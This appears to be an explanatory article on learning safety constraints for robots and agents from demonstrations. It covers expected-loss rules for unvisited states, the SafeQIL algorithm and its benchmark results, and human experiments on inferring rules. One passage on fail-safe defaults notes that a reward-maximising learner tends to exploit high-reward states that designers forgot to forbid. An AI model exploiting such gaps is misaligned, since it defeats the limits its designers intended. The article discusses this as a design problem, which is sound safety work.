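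Qadri and colleagues suggest that constraints might transfer better if the learner described states by features that don't depend on the dynamics. For a vehicle approaching a wall, one such feature could be the braking needed to stop in time, as a percentage of the vehicle's maximum. At 20 metres per second, the truck reaches 100% at 50 metres from the wall and the car at 25 metres, so a single limit of 100% is right for both. But the designer has to know each vehicle's braking power and guess in advance that braking is what matters.

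## Deciding about the states that remain open

Some states stay unresolved after all the demonstrations and tests because nobody had a reason to visit them. The forbid-unseen rule forbids all of these states and the minimal-constraint rule allows them all, but a practitioner can use different rules for different parts of the state space. A hospital could let its porter robot use any ordinary corridor, including those no porter walked, but keep it out of every unvisited room in the X-ray department. A wrong guess in a corridor might block a trolley, while one in the X-ray department could expose someone to radiation.

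### Weighing the gain against the possible loss

Let G be the reward an agent gains by entering an open state instead of taking its best permitted alternative. Let p be the probability that the state is forbidden, and L the loss if it is. Entering pays on average only if

G > p × L

This assumes that the agent collects G in either case and also suffers L if the state turns out to be forbidden. G/p is then the break-even loss, the largest L at which entering still makes sense.

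On the errand with the new destination, route D takes two steps and the best demonstrated route takes six, so G is 4. If the prior probability that D is forbidden is 10%, the ten earlier trips without D raise p to about 10.5%. The break-even loss is therefore about 38 steps' worth of reward. The agent should take D if a violation would lose less than that, and otherwise keep to the longer route.

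| Prior probability that D is forbidden | After ten trips | Break-even loss before the trips | Break-even loss after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.05% | 400 | 381 |
| 10% | 10.5% | 40 | 38 |
| 50% | 51.2% | 8 | 7.8 |
| 90% | 90.4% | 4.4 | 4.4 |

The ten trips lower the break-even loss by at most 5%, while changing the prior from 10% to 1% multiplies it by ten. The decision about a state like D therefore depends almost entirely on the prior and the stakes, rather than on the demonstrations.

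An agent following the forbid-unseen rule acts as if p × L exceeded every possible gain, while one following the minimal-constraint rule acts as if p × L were zero. A literal hard constraint has an infinite L, so the agent would avoid any state with p above zero, including the demonstrated states once the designer admits that a demonstrator might have made a mistake. A practitioner therefore needs either a finite L or a cap on p. A cap suits harms that nobody is willing to weigh against gains, such as injuries. A cap of 1% closes D for every prior in the table, however large the gain.

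The risk calculation should cover whole routes. If a route crosses ten open cells and each has an independent 2% chance of being forbidden, the chance that at least one is forbidden is about 18%. If a single hazard would make all ten forbidden, the chance is 2%.

### What changes the answer

The gain G from entering a state depends on the alternatives. On the original errand, D takes eight steps and B takes three, so G is negative and nobody needs to decide whether D is safe. If roadworks close B and C, the only alternative to D is to abandon the errand. Suppose finishing it is worth 30 steps and staying put is worth nothing. The gain from D is then 22, and the break-even loss is about 210. An agent that can hand the errand to a person has a better fallback, so it gains less by entering D. If stopping is dangerous, as it is for a car on a motorway, G also includes the harm avoided by not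 stopping.

L depends on whether the harm can be reversed. A robot that wanders into a private garden can leave, but one that falls through a bridge can't undo the fall. L should also be an average over possible harms, because a rare harm may be much worse than the typical one. Suppose that 99 out of 100 violations on D would lose the agent 10 steps and the other would lose it 10,000. The typical loss is well below 38, but the average is about 110, so the agent should stay out.

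Repetition can favour entering D. If the agent runs the errand 100 times and a single crossing shows whether D is forbidden, it risks the loss once and, if D is safe, saves 4 steps on every trip. This raises the break-even loss to about 3,400, but only if the agent can survive the violation and detect it. A robot without a radiation sensor could take a forbidden shortcut 100 times without learning that it is forbidden, so its break-even loss stays at 38 per trip.

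An agent may also be able to check whether D is safe before entering, by looking at the bridge or asking someone. A reliable check lets it enter D in the 89.5% of cases in which D is safe, for an average gain of 3.6 steps. If the penalty for a violation is 100, the agent would refuse D without a check, so the check is worth up to 3.6 steps. If the penalty is 20, entering without a check already gains 1.9 steps on average, so the check is worth only 1.7 steps.

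Another check is to request a demonstration, such as the errand with a parcel on D. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* automates such requests and needs no examples of unsafe behaviour. The forbidden region could bulge outwards or curve inwards at the point where the learner's estimate is most uncertain, so the learner computes two pairs of start and goal states, one for each shape.

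If the demonstrator doesn't know whether the state is forbidden, a request only shifts the risk to them, which may be acceptable for a garden but not for a bridge.

### SafeQIL: trading caution against reward inside the value estimates

SafeQIL, an algorithm by Papadopoulos and Vouros, makes a similar trade-off without producing a constraint set. It learns by acting in the environment and builds on soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm that estimates the value of each action and rewards the policy for acting somewhat randomly.

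SafeQIL trains a classifier to estimate φ(s), the probability that state s comes from the demonstrations and not from the learner's own runs. The learner's reward at each step is in effect

φ(s) × task reward + (1 − φ(s)) × log φ(s)

The logarithm is 0 when φ is 1 and falls without limit as φ approaches 0. If the task reward is 1, the combined reward is 0.89 at φ = 0.9, 0.15 at φ = 0.5 and −1.97 at φ = 0.1. Papadopoulos and Vouros designed the method so that an agent that has strayed can start earning task reward again by returning to familiar states.

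The second component limits the learner's value estimates. For each state in the learner's own runs, SafeQIL finds the most similar demonstrated state and estimates the value of the demonstrator's action there. If the learner's estimate for its own state is higher, training pushes it down, using the squared excess weighted by 1 − φ. For example, if the learner's estimate is 10 and the estimate for the demonstrated action is 6, the squared excess is 16, which the weight reduces to 8 at φ = 0.5 and 1.6 at φ = 0.9. Half of every training batch comes from the demonstrations, which ties the value estimates to the rewards the demonstrator received.

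The lookup is a weak point because it uses cosine similarity, which compares the proportions between a state's numbers and ignores their size. If a state consists of a distance to a wall and a speed, the lookup treats a car 10 metres away at 20 m/s as identical to one 1 metre away at 2 m/s. With brakes of 8 m/s², the first car needs 25 metres to stop and crashes, while the second needs 0.25 metres and is safe. The formula in the paper also selects the state with the lowest similarity, although the text describes selecting the closest one, so anyone reimplementing the method should check the sign. Papadopoulos and Vouros list the lookup's simplicity among their method's limitations.

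In the expected-loss rule, 1 − φ stands in for p and −log φ for L. Both depend only on how familiar a state is, so an unvisited flower bed and an unvisited lion's den receive the same penalty. The classifier also can't distinguish A from D, so SafeQIL is in effect a softened forbid-unseen rule.

Papadopoulos and Vouros tested SafeQIL on four simulated robot tasks. For each task, a person recorded 40 demonstrations with a keyboard and never broke the constraint. The table gives the average reward over three training runs, followed by the average safety cost, which adds up the violations in a run. The variational method learns a probability distribution over constraints, and the imitation method is a version of GAIL built on SAC.

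| Task | SAC, no constraint | Variational | Imitation | SafeQIL | Person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach goals among hazards | 27.5 / 49.2 | 21.9 / 63.0 | 7.2 / 44.8 | 5.3 / 34.2 | 11.4 / 0 |
| Circle inside a boundary | 58.8 / 392.2 | 26.3 / 5.5 | 11.9 / 34.0 | 27.1 / 29.3 | 24.3 / 0 |
| Drive to buttons | 19.5 / 299.3 | −14.1 / 34.7 | 0.1 / 98.2 | −3.8 / 70.1 | 14.1 / 0 |
| Push a box | 1.5 / 245.4 | −9.1 / 55.8 | 0.8 / 88.0 | −0.6 / 57.2 | 7.5 / 0 |

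SafeQIL reduced cost by 30% to 92% compared with the unconstrained agent. It also had a lower cost than Anwar and colleagues' method on every task, under both settings that Papadopoulos and Vouros report for that method.

The researchers rank the methods by the percentage of cost removed for each percentage point of reward given up. SafeQIL came first on the hazard task, the variational method on the circle task and imitation on the box task. On the button task, imitation led by 0.68 to 0.64, but SafeQIL led by 0.39 to 0.34 when they counted one standard deviation against each method. SafeQIL's cost on that task was 70 with a standard deviation of 73, so three runs are too few to determine the order.

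The ratio doesn't account for how bad a violation is, but subtracting a weighted cost from the reward does. On the hazard task, SafeQIL beats the unconstrained agent only if the weight is above about 1.5 units of reward per unit of cost. On the circle task the threshold is 0.09, but the variational method beats SafeQIL at any weight above 0.03. The best method therefore depends on the weight, which only the user can supply.

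Robots in this benchmark earn reward mainly for getting closer to a target, so a robot that stood still would score about zero. On the two car tasks, SafeQIL scored below zero and also committed violations, so standing still would probably have been better however little weight violations are given. The person who supplied the demonstrations earned more reward than SafeQIL on three of the four tasks, with no violations. So much of the apparent conflict between safety and reward in these results comes from the learning method.

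Papadopoulos and Vouros removed one component at a time on the hazard task to measure what each contributes. Every removal lowered the average reward, and all but one also lowered the average cost. The exception was the penalty for unfamiliar states, whose removal raised the cost from 34 to 45. Removing the training on demonstrated steps lowered the cost to 8, but the reward fell to −3.7. Removing the cap on optimism changed the averages little but made the cost vary much more between runs.

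The researchers doubled the dataset three times, up to 320 demonstrations, and most methods became less reliable. They suggest that the person's driving style drifted between recording sessions, so similar states were paired with conflicting actions. Collecting more recordings of the same task may therefore leave the open states undecided and make the evidence about the others less clear.

### Defaults in computer security and in human rule learning

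When nobody can estimate p or L, the designer needs a default. Computer security has a well-established one, called fail-safe defaults, which gives users access only with explicit permission. The reason is that people notice wrongly denied access sooner than wrongly granted access. Someone left off a list of permitted users soon complains, but an omission from a list of excluded users can go unnoticed for years because everything seems to work.

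This argument applies only in part to learned constraints. A porter robot that needlessly avoids a corridor just takes a longer route, and perhaps nobody complains. People notice a collision at once, but they may not notice the robot passing through a private ward every night. Before adopting the security default, a practitioner should ask which of the two errors someone would notice. Security engineers also have to expect intruders who search for gaps. A learner that maximises reward has a similar effect without intent, because its search favours high-reward states that the designer forgot to forbid. The case for a closed default is therefore stronger when the optimiser is stronger.

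Which of the two defaults people use depends on the kind of rule they were taught. Nichols and Gaus (2018), in *Unspoken Rules*, found that participants who learned prohibitions tended to infer that everything else was permitted, while those who learned permissions tended to infer that everything else was prohibited. Participants who learned one rule of each kind still tended to assume that everything else was permitted. This tendency was weaker when the action could cause harm, which fits the expected-loss rule, since a larger L calls for more caution. *Moral Learning in the Open Society*, by Gaus and Nichols, reports the same effect of teaching permissions or prohibitions.

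Stegall, Mikhail and colleagues (2023), in *Underdetermination and Obligation Rules*, repeated the basic test with 80 adults. Participants read about a farm with four barns and a rule book for mice that contained only two rules. Half read that mice may visit the red barn and the yellow barn, and half that mice must not visit them. All then rated whether a mouse may visit the green barn, from 1 (not permissible) to 6 (permissible). The average rating was 1.93 after the permissions and 5.74 after the prohibitions. Another 40 adults read that mice must visit the two barns, and their average of 4.02 was not reliably above the midpoint. Among 103 children aged four to six, the type of rule had no significant effect overall, although older children were more likely than younger ones to infer from prohibitions that whatever is not forbidden is allowed.

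Nichols and Gaus explain the pattern by learners' assumption that the teacher knows the rules and picks informative examples. An invented calculation shows how much this assumption adds. Suppose that either all four barns are open or only the red and yellow ones are, and that the teacher names two open barns at random. If only two are open, the teacher has to name red and yellow. If all four are open, that pair comes up one time in six. Hearing red and yellow named therefore raises the probability that the green barn is closed from 10% to 40%, while ten errands without D raised it from 10% to only 10.5%.

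A demonstration shows that something is allowed. But someone running errands doesn't choose routes in order to teach, so leaving a route out doesn't mean they consider it forbidden. Forbidding unseen states is more reasonable when the demonstrator set out to show every permitted way. Practitioners can therefore decide better if they ask demonstrators whether their recordings are meant to be complete, and for which part of the state space.

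### Three labels and what to do with each

A third label, like the "unsure" of Chou and colleagues, distinguishes an open state such as D from a demonstrated one such as B. A practitioner who uses probabilities can get a similar result by trying both a low and a high prior and checking whether the answer changes.

Whether the prior is 1% or 50%, ten trips without A make it at least 99.8% likely that A is forbidden, so the evidence is enough to decide about A if the model of the demonstrator is right. The probability that D is forbidden is 1% with the lower prior and 51% with the higher one, so the decision about D depends almost entirely on the prior.

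| Label | Which states get it | Policy |
|---|---|---|
| Allowed | A trustworthy demonstrator went there, or the person responsible has approved it | Enter freely, under the conditions in which the demonstrator did |
| Forbidden | A known rule covers it, or the probability exceeds a chosen level, such as 95%, even from the low prior | Never enter, and review the label if a trustworthy demonstrator does |
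| Open | Everything else | Decide for each task, in the steps below |

For an open state:

1. If a permitted route does at least as well, take it and leave the state open.
2. Otherwise, compute the break-even loss for the high prior and for the low one. For D on the new errand, these are about 8 and 381.
3. Enter if the estimated loss is below both figures, and refuse if it is above both. A muddy path that costs 5 steps would pass, and a lion would not.
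4. If the loss lies between the two figures, look, ask or request a demonstration, and use the fallback until the answer arrives.

The constraint should store the probability, the estimated loss and the reason for each label, not just the label "allowed" or "forbidden", because the gain changes with every errand and the agent has to repeat the calculation.

Entries into open states also need a limit when many agents share the same labels. If 50 robots all take D on the same morning and D is forbidden, they commit 50 violations. Sending one robot first and checking what happened limits this to one violation, provided that the violation is visible.
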